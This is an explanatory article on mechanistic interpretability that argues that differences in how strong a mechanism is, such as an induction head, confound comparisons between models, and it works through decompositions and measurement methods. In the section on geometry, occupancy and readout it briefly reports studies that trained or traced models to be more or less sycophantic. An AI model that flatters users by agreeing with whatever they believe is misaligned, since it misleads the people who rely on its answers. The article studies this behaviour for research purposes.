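# Differences in Mechanism Strength as a Confound in Mechanistic Comparisons Between Models

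## What a mechanistic comparison between models compares

A mechanistic comparison between language models compares the inner workings of two models to explain why they behave differently. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a trained network's parameters and internal signals to work out how the network produces its outputs. Two models can use a component's output in exactly the same way and still behave differently if the component is stronger in one model and so produces more output there. Unequal strength is then a confound, meaning a factor that varies along with the one under study and can produce the same result. Researchers often find the same kind of component in two models, see that one model copies more from its prompt than the other, and conclude that the models use the component differently, but this conclusion does not follow if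 the component's strength also differs.

The problem has no settled name or standard treatment. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field lacks clear principles even for deciding when a finding about one model holds for another. Some recent interpretability studies have encountered parts of the problem while pursuing other questions, and statisticians face a similar problem when they compare groups. An account of the problem has to draw on both the interpretability studies and the statistical work.

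### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. For each position in the text, the model holds a long vector of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream is the only connection between layers, and each layer takes its input from it and adds its result back in. Whatever an early layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

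The layers alternate between MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which work on each position separately, and attention layers, which move information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the stream. A head's work has two parts. The first determines the attention pattern, which is how much weight the head gives to each earlier position when the model processes the current one. The second determines what the head takes from a position it attends to and what it writes into the stream. To show how separable these parts are, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice and imposing all the attention patterns from the first run on the second. In their paper's simplified models, which have only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The separation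 matters when we call a head "strong", since a head may attend almost completely to the right token and still write very little, or attend weakly and write a lot.

After the last layer, a single matrix called the unembedding turns the final state of the residual stream into logits. Researchers also call it the output head, but it is not an attention head.

Interesting behaviour usually depends on a group of components working together, called a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They add that this definition depends on the method, because selecting connections or scoring the result differently will return a different circuit.

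Researchers find out which components matter by intervening on them. In ablation, they set a component's contribution to zero or to an average and see what changes in the output. Ablation is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways to ablate each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a much-studied early OpenAI model, on a copying task. One intervenes before the layer's output projection combines the heads, and the other intervenes after. The paper treats only the first as correct, and the two methods' effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057).

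Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard form, which takes three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but restores one component's activation from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that matters for the answer. The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda used random noise instead of swapping one landmark for another, the peak effect of the MLP layers in GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher. The stored activation can also come from a different model, so patching can be used to compare models.

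### The induction head, defined twice

The induction head is the best-known example of a component found in many models. It finds an earlier copy of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) illustrates the effect with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. As induction heads form during training, models get better at completing "Dursleys", a name that has already occurred several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" has followed every earlier "Mrs", so the heads promote it here too, even though it is wrong.

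Researchers use two definitions of an induction head, which rest on different evidence. The older one describes a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, where two heads work in sequence. The previous-token head, in the first layer, writes a record of the preceding token into each position. The induction head, in the second layer, uses these records to find a position whose preceding token matches the current token, attends to that position, and raises the logit of the token there. A one-layer model cannot do this because the second head needs the first head's output.

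Olsson and colleagues wanted to make claims about much larger models, where MLPs make this kind of weight analysis far more complicated, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. The researcher feeds the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeats the sequence. A head qualifies if it attends back to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and if its output raises the attended token's logit (copying). The tokens are random so that a head can't score well by attending to any earlier word that would plausibly come next, as it could on ordinary prose.

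A head can meet the second definition without meeting the first. It might match the last three tokens instead of one, or get its information through a longer chain of earlier heads, and still score about the same. The score also doesn't measure what the head does on natural text. Olsson and colleagues found heads with high scores that seemed to match words across languages in translated passages. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, separated two kinds of induction head, one that copies individual tokens and one that copies whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-level kind, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim. Finding induction heads in two models therefore doesn't establish that the heads use the same mechanism or do the same thing on natural text.

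The second definition also gives a result that is a matter of degree, and this property matters most here. In a footnote, Olsson and colleagues concede that real heads show the two properties imperfectly and that the measurements form a continuum, though a clear subset of heads is well above chance. The continuum is wide in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the model's heads had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

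### Where strength enters the comparison

The usual comparison between two models goes as follows.

1. Find the head or circuit in model A, by a score or by ablation.
2. Find its counterpart in model B with the same test.
3. Measure the behaviour of interest in both models.
4. Explain the difference in behaviour by a difference in how the models use the head.

Differences in strength become a confound when the researcher looks for a mechanism's counterpart in the other model, because the search reduces a graded score to a yes or no. With a cut-off of 0.3, a head that scores 0.35 and a head that scores 0.95 both count as induction heads. The later steps then treat the two models as having the same mechanism and don't recover the difference in strength.

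Such differences are common enough to worry about. Trott measured attention to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open research models, using nine training runs at each of four sizes. The runs all used the same training data, and heads that attend to the previous token appeared at nearly the same point in each. But the most specialised head's attention to that token peaked higher in larger models. Trott did not test what these heads contribute to predictions. Further training of a single model can have a similar effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) presents post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, as tuning a mechanism that already existed.

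Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, compared seven base models, trained only to predict text, with eight instruct models, which had also gone through post-training. The models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving, each of which appeared four times, separated by other words. Ren and Wang measured how much the margin in favour of the correct answer grew from the first exposure to the fourth, on a logarithmic scale. It grew by 5.04 to 6.89 in the base models. Most instruct models showed a smaller gain, and in two of them repetition made the answer worse. In the base models, the gain went along with attention to earlier occurrences of the word, and ablating the heads associated with retrieving those occurrences sharply reduced the gain. The same ablation had no such effect in the instruct models. Ren and Wang conclude that the two types of model process repetition in qualitatively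 different ways.

The ablation result fits that conclusion, but it would also fit if the retrieval heads were simply weaker in the instruct models. Removing them would then have less effect, even if the later layers worked just as they do in the base models. Other evidence in the study is harder to explain by strength alone. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers in the prompt with dots, repetition still helped the base models a little, but seven of the eight instruct models did worse than on first exposure. A weaker version of a helpful mechanism should help less, not do harm. Strength could explain this result only with the additional assumption that a second mechanism pushes the other way and becomes visible once the first is weak, which is possible. Ren and Wang may well be right, but the ablation supports their case less than it appears to.

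A mechanism is an identified part of a model, such as an attention head or a circuit, that performs a stated operation. Mechanism strength is how strongly a model performs that operation according to a stated measure, though such measures are imperfect. The readout is everything after the mechanism that turns its output into behaviour. For an attention head in the middle of a model, this includes all the later layers as well as the output head. Two models can behave differently because their mechanisms differ in strength, because their readouts differ, or both. Matching means making mechanism strength equal across models, either by selecting cases where it is already equal or by intervening to make it equal. If the models still behave differently after a good match, unequal strength on the matched measure cannot be the cause.

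### Senses of "the same mechanism"

Comparing the strength of a mechanism in two models presupposes that the models share it. Trott lists five ways in which circuits in different models might correspond, including the position of their components, the function of those components, and when they emerge in training. The main candidate criteria for a comparison of strength are position, function and causal role.

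Location is the easiest thing to compare and the least informative. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect the second head of layer four to do the same thing in two separately trained models. *LEMON* (2026) includes a direct test on two models that each have 32 layers of 32 heads. Both models had heads whose attention strongly signaled hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but the two grids of scores had a correlation of only 0.04. Differences in wiring are also unreliable evidence that mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the input tokens were. The circuits looked different across frequency bands, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, and connections specific to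 one band also worked for the others. These comparisons were made within each model. A difference in wiring between models is even weaker evidence, because their components do not line up.

Two mechanisms have the same function if they perform the same operation, wherever they are in their models. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to make a version of this precise. They define two models as sharing an interpretation if every possible implementation of one model's algorithm also implements the other's. They estimate this by altering parts of each model that do not matter for the task, then checking whether the two original models can still be distinguished using the internal representations of the altered ones. They tested the method on completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to",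 where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva's results were consistent with this, as their measure averaged 0.13 between the two families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, a high value does not imply equal strength, because the measure depends on how well a linear transformation can map one model's representations onto the other's, and such a transformation can compensate for a difference in scale.

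Causal role concerns what the mechanism's output goes on to do. In Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*|

The suggested test of whether a circuit plays the same role in two models is to knock it out in each and see whether behaviour changes in similar ways. Finding heads by the same procedure in both models does not test this. Rerunning the pipeline from the copying-task study of GPT-2 small on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, also turned up heads that mattered, but at different coordinates. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* treats this result as support for the procedure, and explicitly not as evidence that a head plays the same role in both models.

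The strength of a mechanism is the amount of some operation it performs, so strengths can be compared between two models only if the operation is the same in both. A shared location is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, although the same coordinates are a sensible place to begin searching in a base model and its post-trained descendant, because post-training starts from the base model's weights. Ablation or patching also has to show that the mechanism affects the behaviour in each model, since otherwise its strength could not explain the behaviour. But the researcher should not require the effect to be equally large in both models, because the change in behaviour for a given amount of the operation depends on the readout, and the comparison is meant to test whether the readouts differ.

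## How unequal strength misleads, in numbers

A straight line is the simplest way to write down how behaviour depends on a mechanism and its readout. For a single model, let

Y = a + gS

Here Y is the amount of the behaviour, S is the strength of the mechanism, and g is the readout gain, which is how much the behaviour changes per unit of strength. The constant a covers contributions to the behaviour that don't pass through the mechanism, such as those from other heads that do similar work. For an induction head, Y might be how far the model favours the token that followed the current one earlier in the context, and S how strongly the head promotes that token. Real models are rarely this simple, but the equation is enough to show how a comparison goes wrong.

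### A difference in three parts

Suppose two models, A and B, each follow such a line with their own values. Apart from any gap between a_A and a_B, their behaviour differs by g_A S_A − g_B S_B. To divide this up, write A's strength as B's strength plus the difference between them, do the same for the gain, and multiply out:

g_A S_A − g_B S_B = g_B(S_A − S_B) + S_B(g_A − g_B) + (g_A − g_B)(S_A − S_B)

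The first term, the strength effect, is how much B's behaviour would change if its mechanism became as strong as A's while its readout stayed the same. The second, the readout effect, is how much B's behaviour would change if it kept its own strength and took on A's gain. The third is an interaction, which arises because extra strength changes behaviour more in a model with a higher gain. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, gives the same three-part formula for any outcome that depends on two factors, and argues that the interaction belongs to neither of them. She compares this to a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so the pleasure can't be credited to just one of them.

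In an invented example, the mechanism has a strength of 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, the readout gain is 2 in A and 3 in B, and a is zero in both. A therefore shows more of the behaviour, 1.6 against 1.2. A researcher who finds the mechanism in both models and compares only their behaviour would probably conclude that A makes more use of it, although a unit of strength has less effect on behaviour in A than in B. The strength effect is 1.2, the readout effect is −0.4 and the interaction is −0.4, which add up to the observed difference of 0.4.

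Ablation is misleading in the same way. Removing the mechanism sets S to zero and lowers the behaviour by gS, which is 1.6 in A and 1.2 in B, so A again appears to use the mechanism more. The effect of an ablation depends on the strength as well as the gain, which was the problem with Ren and Wang's ablation result.

Matching does correct it, but the size of the answer depends on the strength at which the researcher matches.

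| Strength in both models | Behaviour of A | Behaviour of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | −0.8 |

B shows more of the behaviour in both rows, but its lead is twice as large at a strength of 0.8. Both figures are equally correct, so reporting a readout effect of −0.4 without the strength is incomplete.

At any common strength s, the difference between the models is (a_A − a_B) + (g_A − g_B)s. Matching strength does not remove a gap in a, so a difference at one matched strength does not prove that the gains differ. Matching at two strengths can distinguish a gap in a from a gap in gain, because subtracting one difference from the other cancels the gap in a. In the table, the difference falls by 0.4 as the strength rises by 0.4, so g_A − g_B = −1.

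When a differs between the models, even the sign of the difference in behaviour can depend on the strength at which they are matched. Suppose a is 0.6 higher in A and everything else stays the same. A then shows 0.2 more of the behaviour than B when both have a strength of 0.4, but 0.2 less when both are at 0.8, because the two lines cross at a strength of 0.6.

### One curve, two slopes

Behaviour measured as a probability cannot follow a rising straight line for long, because no probability exceeds 1. Take a second invented example, in which A and B have exactly the same readout and both turn strength into probability by

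p = σ(6(S − 0.5))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With the same strengths as before, A shows the behaviour with probability 0.86 and B with probability 0.35. Now suppose a researcher raises the strength slightly in each model and records how much the probability responds. The response per unit of strength is about 0.73 in A and 1.37 in B. B's readout looks nearly twice as sensitive, but the two models lie on one curve, with A on its flatter upper part and B near its steep middle. At any common strength they would behave identically.

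Dividing the behaviour by the strength does not correct for unequal strength. It gives 1.07 for A and 0.89 for B, which falsely suggests that A has the more sensitive readout. Division recovers the gain only if behaviour is exactly proportional to strength. If the relationship is a straight line, Y = a + gS, then Y/S equals g + a/S, and a positive a raises the ratio more when the mechanism is weaker. Two models with a gain of 2 and a constant of 1 would score 3.25 at a strength of 0.8 and 4.5 at a strength of 0.4. Subtracting the behaviour at zero strength before dividing removes the constant but not the effect of curvature, and the ratios in the logistic example are still 1.01 and 0.77. Ablation also gives a false difference, since removing the mechanism lowers the probability by 0.81 in A and 0.31 in B.

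Using log-odds instead of probabilities helps in this example. The log-odds of the behaviour, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal 6S − 3 in both models, so they rise linearly with S. Measuring differences between logits therefore avoids the saturation caused by the final conversion of scores into probabilities, but saturation can still occur inside the network, where a later component may respond to the mechanism only up to a limit. A more general safeguard is to measure behaviour over a range of strengths in each model and compare the resulting dose-response curves at the same strength.

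Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. In the first example, A's behaviour at equal strength is always two thirds of B's. The difference between the models grows with strength but the ratio stays constant, so researchers should state the scale when they make a claim about an interaction.

### When to leave strength unequal

Whether unequal strength is a problem depends on the question. Training determines both how strong a model's mechanism is and how the later layers use its output, and both affect behaviour. If the question is whether A shows more of the behaviour than B, strength is a mediator (a step between cause and outcome), and the observed difference of 0.4 needs no correction. Strength is a confounder if the question is whether the readouts differ.

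Matching strength gives the wrong answer to a question about the total difference. Suppose post-training weakens a model's induction heads and changes nothing else, so the model copies less than before. Matching the heads' strength would remove the whole difference and wrongly suggest that post-training had no effect on copying. Similarly, someone who wants the most of the behaviour in the first example should choose A, even though B does better at equal strength.

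A matched comparison estimates a controlled direct effect, which in statistics means the difference between two groups when the mediator has the same fixed value in both. "Direct" means only that the effect does not pass through this mediator. Each fixed value defines a separate effect, so the table above contains two controlled direct effects.

A mediator can also be equalised in more than one way. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, re-analysed survey data on the wages of Black and white men in the United States. Test scores in youth partly mediate the wage gap, and childhood socioeconomic status affects both test scores and wages. The gap was −0.41 on a logarithmic scale. They estimated that equalising test scores alone would reduce it to −0.14, while equalising both test scores and childhood status would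 reduce it to −0.11. They estimated that equalising test scores only among men of the same childhood status would also leave a gap of −0.11, but from a starting gap of −0.30, which already excludes the contribution of childhood status. The resulting reductions of 66%, 74% and 65% are similar in size but measure different quantities.

In a language model, head strength corresponds to the test scores, and the signals from earlier layers correspond to childhood status. A model whose earlier layers represent the preceding token more clearly may have a stronger induction head and also supply better information to other components. Equalising head strength alone does not equalise the information those components receive, so the remaining difference may come from the earlier layers rather than the readout. Comparing only cases in which the signals from earlier layers also match comes closer to isolating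 the readout.

The estimate for test scores assumes that nothing else influences both the scores and the wages once race, childhood status and basic covariates are held constant. A researcher who selects prompts on which two heads happen to be equally strong must make the same kind of assumption. A researcher who intervenes on the head to set its strength directly needs this kind of assumption less.

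### The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

Economists have worked on this problem since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a method for studying wage gaps. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition fits a separate regression to each group and divides the gap in average outcomes into an explained part, due to differences in measured characteristics such as years of experience, and an unexplained part, due to differences in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. In a comparison of models, mechanism strength is the characteristic and readout gain is its regression coefficient.

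Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, write the method in a form that does not require straight lines. Let X be the characteristics, let m_H(X) be the average outcome in group H for given characteristics, and let E_H and E_K be averages over the members of groups H and K. Then

E_H[Y] − E_K[Y] = (E_H[Y] − E_K[m_H(X)]) + (E_K[m_H(X)] − E_K[Y])

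The middle quantity, E_K[m_H(X)], is the average outcome of an imaginary group that has K's characteristics but turns them into outcomes as H does. The first bracket is the explained part and the second is the unexplained part. This version uses H as the reference group. If K is the reference group instead, the imaginary group has H's characteristics and K's way of turning them into outcomes, and the values of both parts generally change.

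For two language models, choosing the reference means choosing the strength at which to match them. With A as the reference in the first example, the imaginary model is A with a strength of 0.4, the explained part is 0.8 and the unexplained part is −0.4. With B as the reference, the imaginary model is B with a strength of 0.8, the explained part is 1.2 and the unexplained part is −0.8. Each version includes the interaction in one of the two parts without showing it separately. In the logistic example, the choice of reference makes no difference if the researcher knows the curve, because the whole gap of 0.50 is then explained either way.

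Fitting straight lines to that same curve can show a readout effect even though the two readouts are identical. If A's local slope is extended down to a strength of 0.4, A appears to show 0.21 more of the behaviour than B at that strength. If B's slope is extended up to 0.8 instead, A appears to show 0.05 less. The sign of the effect therefore depends on which strength is used as the reference.

The sign can reverse even when the model fits well. Quintero and colleagues construct an example from two populations whose blood pressure rises with body mass index along known straight lines. Group H has a mean index of 25 and group K a mean of 27, and H's average blood pressure is lower by 2.4 units. H's blood pressure is lower by 0.4 at K's mean index, which suggests that H's circumstances help, but higher by 0.4 at H's own mean index, which suggests that they harm. The sign changes because the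 lines cross at 26, between the two means.

Suppose there is a single measure of strength, and behaviour plotted against it is a straight line for each model. The difference at matched strength then reverses, depending on which model's strength is used for the match, exactly when the lines cross between the two models' strengths. It can't reverse if strength is positive and one model has both the higher constant and the higher gain. The strength effect can't reverse either if more strength produces more behaviour in both models. With several measures, the strength effect can reverse, because some coefficients may have opposite signs in the two models.

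To measure how often conclusions reverse in practice, Quintero and colleagues ran the decomposition in both directions on many subsets of real data. One set of comparisons looked at hospital deaths among men and women in intensive care. Two others used US census data to compare earnings and health insurance between groups defined by race, sex or country of birth. TabPFN, which appears in the results below, is a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

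| Outcome | Regression model | Comparisons | Either part reverses | Unexplained part reverses | Of these, significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital death | Linear | 139 | 27 | 17 | 0 |
| Hospital death | Neural network | 139 | 62 | 49 | 6 |
| Hospital death | TabPFN | 139 | 76 | 56 | 0 |
| Earnings | Linear | 217 | 35 | 11 | 3 |
| Health insurance | Linear | 183 | 60 | 17 | 2 |
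| Health insurance | Logistic | 183 | 77 | 25 | 0 |

Well-supported reversals of the unexplained part, which corresponds to the readout effect, were rare despite the alarming totals. The significance test was also lenient, since it required only one of the two opposing estimates to differ clearly from zero. Of the 139 hospital subsets, 100 were random samples from the same patients, so the subsets are not independent cases. More flexible regression models produced more reversals than the linear model in the hospital data, but in the earnings data a model built from decision trees produced slightly fewer, 29 against 35.

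Quintero and colleagues also prove that if regression coefficients were equally likely to take any value in a range, the explained part would reverse in half of all cases, and the unexplained part in nearly half when there are many characteristics. The counts from real data are far lower, so real coefficients evidently do not behave like that. None of these figures is a rate for language models, but they are reason enough to follow the paper's advice and report the decomposition in both directions.

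Averaging the two directions is a poor substitute. In the first example, averaging is fairly harmless because the average readout effect is −0.6, the same as matching halfway between the two strengths. But in the version where a is 0.6 higher in A, the differences of 0.2 and −0.2 average to zero, and the models would appear to behave alike at equal strength. Quintero and colleagues object to averaging because a small average can hide two large effects of opposite sign.

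Naszodi prefers to report the interaction separately, and in her census data on couples, assigning it to one factor can change the result. In Romania, changing preferences about a partner's education reduced the share of equally educated couples between 1977 and 2011, but the interaction with changing education levels was about as large and had the opposite sign. Counting the interaction as part of the effect of preferences makes that effect look negligible. For 1977 to 1992, it changes the effect from negative to positive. In the American and Portuguese data, how the interaction was assigned hardly mattered.

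Separating the interaction removes the need to decide which factor changed first, but it still requires a baseline. The three-part formula above uses B. If we use A instead, the strength effect becomes 0.8, the readout effect −0.8 and the interaction +0.4. Naszodi could use the earlier census as her baseline, and a base model is a similarly natural baseline for a comparison with its post-trained descendant. Two separately trained models have no natural baseline. The choice of baseline also doesn't make the parts causal. Jackson and VanderWeele point out that the usual Oaxaca-Blinder procedure does not explicitly deal with factors that influence both the characteristic and the outcome.

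### Geometry, occupancy and readout

A related decomposition now exists for language models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, start from the observation that training can reduce an unwanted behaviour in several ways. It might remove a mechanism, move the model away from the internal states in which the mechanism is active, or weaken the readout from those states. They approximate the probability of a behaviour as

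p ≈ σ(β·z + τ)

where z is the position of the model's internal state in a small space associated with the behaviour. Geometry is the orientation of that space among the model's internal signals, occupancy is where the model's states fall within it, and readout consists of the weights β and the threshold τ. Occupancy corresponds roughly to mechanism strength, β to readout gain and τ to the constant a. Geometry has no counterpart in Y = a + gS, which takes for granted that both models have the same mechanism.

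Wang and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less repetitive, and more or less sycophantic (inclined to agree with whatever the user believes). They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On a scale where 1 means the geometry is unchanged from the base model, the average was 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.939 after DPO. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses its existing geometry.

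The difference in geometry is clear, but the DPO runs also changed behaviour much less than the fine-tuning runs. After fine-tuning, the models trained towards and away from sycophancy gave sycophantic answers probabilities of 0.89 and 0.44. After DPO, the figures were 0.37 and 0.34. The DPO model trained to repeat itself more had a slightly lower repetition rate (0.40) than the one trained to repeat itself less (0.43). A smaller change in geometry may partly reflect a smaller change in behaviour, and comparing the two methods at equal behavioural change would help settle this.

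The division between occupancy and readout is even less secure. Wang and colleagues report that both quantities varied with the training condition, the kind of internal signal and the method of estimation. This may be partly due to how they measure gain. They scale up the component already present in the model and record how the log-odds of the behaviour respond. On the straight line, scaling the mechanism by a factor α gives Y = a + gαS, so the response to α is gS instead of g. In the first example, this measure would be 1.6 for A and 1.2 for B, which ranks the readouts in the wrong order. Their derivation recovers the gain for a push of fixed size along the readout direction, but the reported gains come from scaling, so they seem to mix occupancy with readout.

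Their measure of occupancy doesn't measure strength either. It is the average squared distance of the states from the centre of the behaviour's space on examples with the behaviour, minus the same average on examples without it. Two models can have the same difference at very different overall levels, and the difference can grow merely because the states spread out more. The strength terms in the decomposition require the level in each model, measured on the same inputs and in the same units.

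## Measuring strength in both models

An attention head's work passes through several stages, and researchers measure its strength at different ones. While the model processes position t, the head gives each earlier position j an attention weight α_tj, takes a vector v_j from that position, and adds

o_tj = α_tj W_O v_j

to the residual stream, where W_O is the head's output matrix. A measure taken before this addition misses part of what the head does, while a measure taken after it also picks up the readout.

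### Attention scores

The usual measure for an induction head is the prefix-matching score, which comes from the test with repeated random tokens. If a sequence of N tokens appears twice, the score is

PM = (1/(N − 1)) Σ α(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Each term is the attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence, so a head with a score of 1 always puts all its attention on the right token. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) used this score in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* to follow small models through training, and found that larger training batches left the models with weaker induction heads. Similar scores for retrieval heads, which copy a needed fact from far back in a long text, measure how often, or how strongly, a head attends to the passage that contains the fact.

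An attention score doesn't measure what a head writes, so it can rank a head that doesn't contribute to the answer above one that does. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in a passage from which the model must infer the answer "Yuki". The first head attends with a weight of 0.30 but writes nothing that favours "Yuki", while the second attends with a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that answer's logit.

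The same gap appears in plain copying. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prefix matching and on copying. Of the roughly 50 heads in the top 5% on prefix matching, only seven were also in the top 5% on copying. Chance would give two or three, so the two properties are related. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, likewise got worse results from a score based on attention alone. Aoyama and colleagues, however, found the two properties highly correlated in their models, so they reported mainly prefix matching. An attention score may therefore be good enough for following one kind of small model through training but a poor way to compare heads across large models.

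### Copying scores

A copying score measures which tokens the head promotes. In Aoyama and colleagues' version, the head's output passes directly through the unembedding, which gives a contribution c_v to the logit of every token v. They centre these contributions, keep the positive ones, and compare the contribution to the correct next token b with the contributions to the other tokens in the sequence:

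C = c_b / Σ c_v, for v ≠ b

This is a ratio, so it stays the same if the head's output doubles. It helps establish that heads in two models perform the same operation, but it can't show that one performs it more strongly.

Some researchers multiply a copying score by the prefix-matching score. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of arithmetic in small models, compared the 20 heads that scored highest on such a product with the 20 that mattered most when patched. The lists shared seven heads in a Gemma model and five in a Llama model, but only two in a Qwen model, which is close to chance. Qwen may do this task with other heads. But anyone who used the product to compare strength across the three models would be using a number that relates to the behaviour differently in each model.

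### Direct contribution to the answer's logit

The direct contribution combines where a head attends with what it writes, and expresses the result in logits:

φ_tj = u_y · o_tj = α_tj (u_y · W_O v_j)

Here u_y is the row of the unembedding for the correct answer y. Gema and colleagues add up φ over the passage that contains the fact, then subtract the contribution from an equal length of text elsewhere. They subtract it because a head can raise an answer's logit for reasons unrelated to the passage. Retrieval hardly declined when they ablated heads whose contributions were large but came mostly from other text.

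They tested the score by ablating the heads it ranked highest. In Qwen3-8B, removing 50 heads cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero, while removing 50 heads chosen by the best existing attention-based detector left it at 0.292. They also tried a version that kept the subtraction but replaced φ with plain attention. Across six models, the heads φ found were more important than those plain attention found in three, about equally important in two, and less important in Gemma-3-27B, where removing 20 heads left the overlap at 0.369 with φ and 0.118 with plain attention. No detector was best in every model, so a comparison between models that uses one detector partly measures how well that detector works in each.

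The direct contribution leaves out everything that later layers do with the head's output, which may include erasing it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which six of the eight heads in the third layer write the opposite of what an early head wrote, erasing 90.7% of it. The early head can have a large direct contribution although little of its output survives. The direct contribution can also understate a head's effect, when the head works mainly through other heads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) took the 45 components with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, and patched each one. The total effects were only loosely related to the direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one head had a large total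 effect that came almost entirely through later heads.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation and patching capture these indirect effects as well. The effect of ablating a head is usually

Δ = ln p(y | intact model) − ln p(y | head ablated)

and the effect of patching is the corresponding change in the answer's score.

The intervention has to change the right component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared a correct method of ablating heads in GPT-2 small with a faulty one found in existing code. The faulty method sets a head-sized slice to zero after the output projection has mixed the heads, so it removes part of every head's contribution instead of isolating one head. The two methods' effects were almost uncorrelated, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no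 heads. If one research group studies model A with the correct method and another studies model B with the faulty one, the models will appear to rely on different heads even if they don't.

A correct ablation measures how much a head matters for a task, not how strongly it performs a particular operation. Three of the five heads that mattered most for copying in GPT-2 small were in the first layer. They can't be induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. The paper therefore claims only that removing these heads affects copying.

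The effect also depends on how fragile the task is. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ranked retrieval heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using eight tasks of extracting facts from company filings. They then ablated the heads found for one task at a time and tested the model on all eight. The damage caused by ablating a task's heads was only weakly correlated between models (R² of 0.02 to 0.15), while the damage to each task's performance was more strongly correlated (R² of 0.18 to 0.59).

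Another complication is self-repair, where later components partly make up for the missing head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct answer's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 2 logits directly and the answer's logit falls by only 0.5 when it is gone, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. The study found that self-repair occurs across models but is incomplete and noisy. Two equally strong heads will have different ablation effects if one model repairs itself more.

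Ablating one mechanism can also remove part of another, which makes the first look stronger than it is. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The two groups barely overlapped in the 12 models tested, but function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing induction heads made the models worse at learning a task from examples. But in models with over a billion parameters, removing only induction heads outside the top 2% of function-vector heads had about the same effect as removing random heads. Much of the apparent strength of induction therefore came from heads that also acted as function-vector heads.

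### How much of the readout each measure includes

| Measure | Part of the readout included | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | None | Ignores what the head writes |
| Copying score | Output head | Ignores how much the head writes |
| Direct contribution | Output head | Ignores what later layers do |
| Ablation or patching | All of it | Mixes strength with gain, self-repair and other mechanisms |

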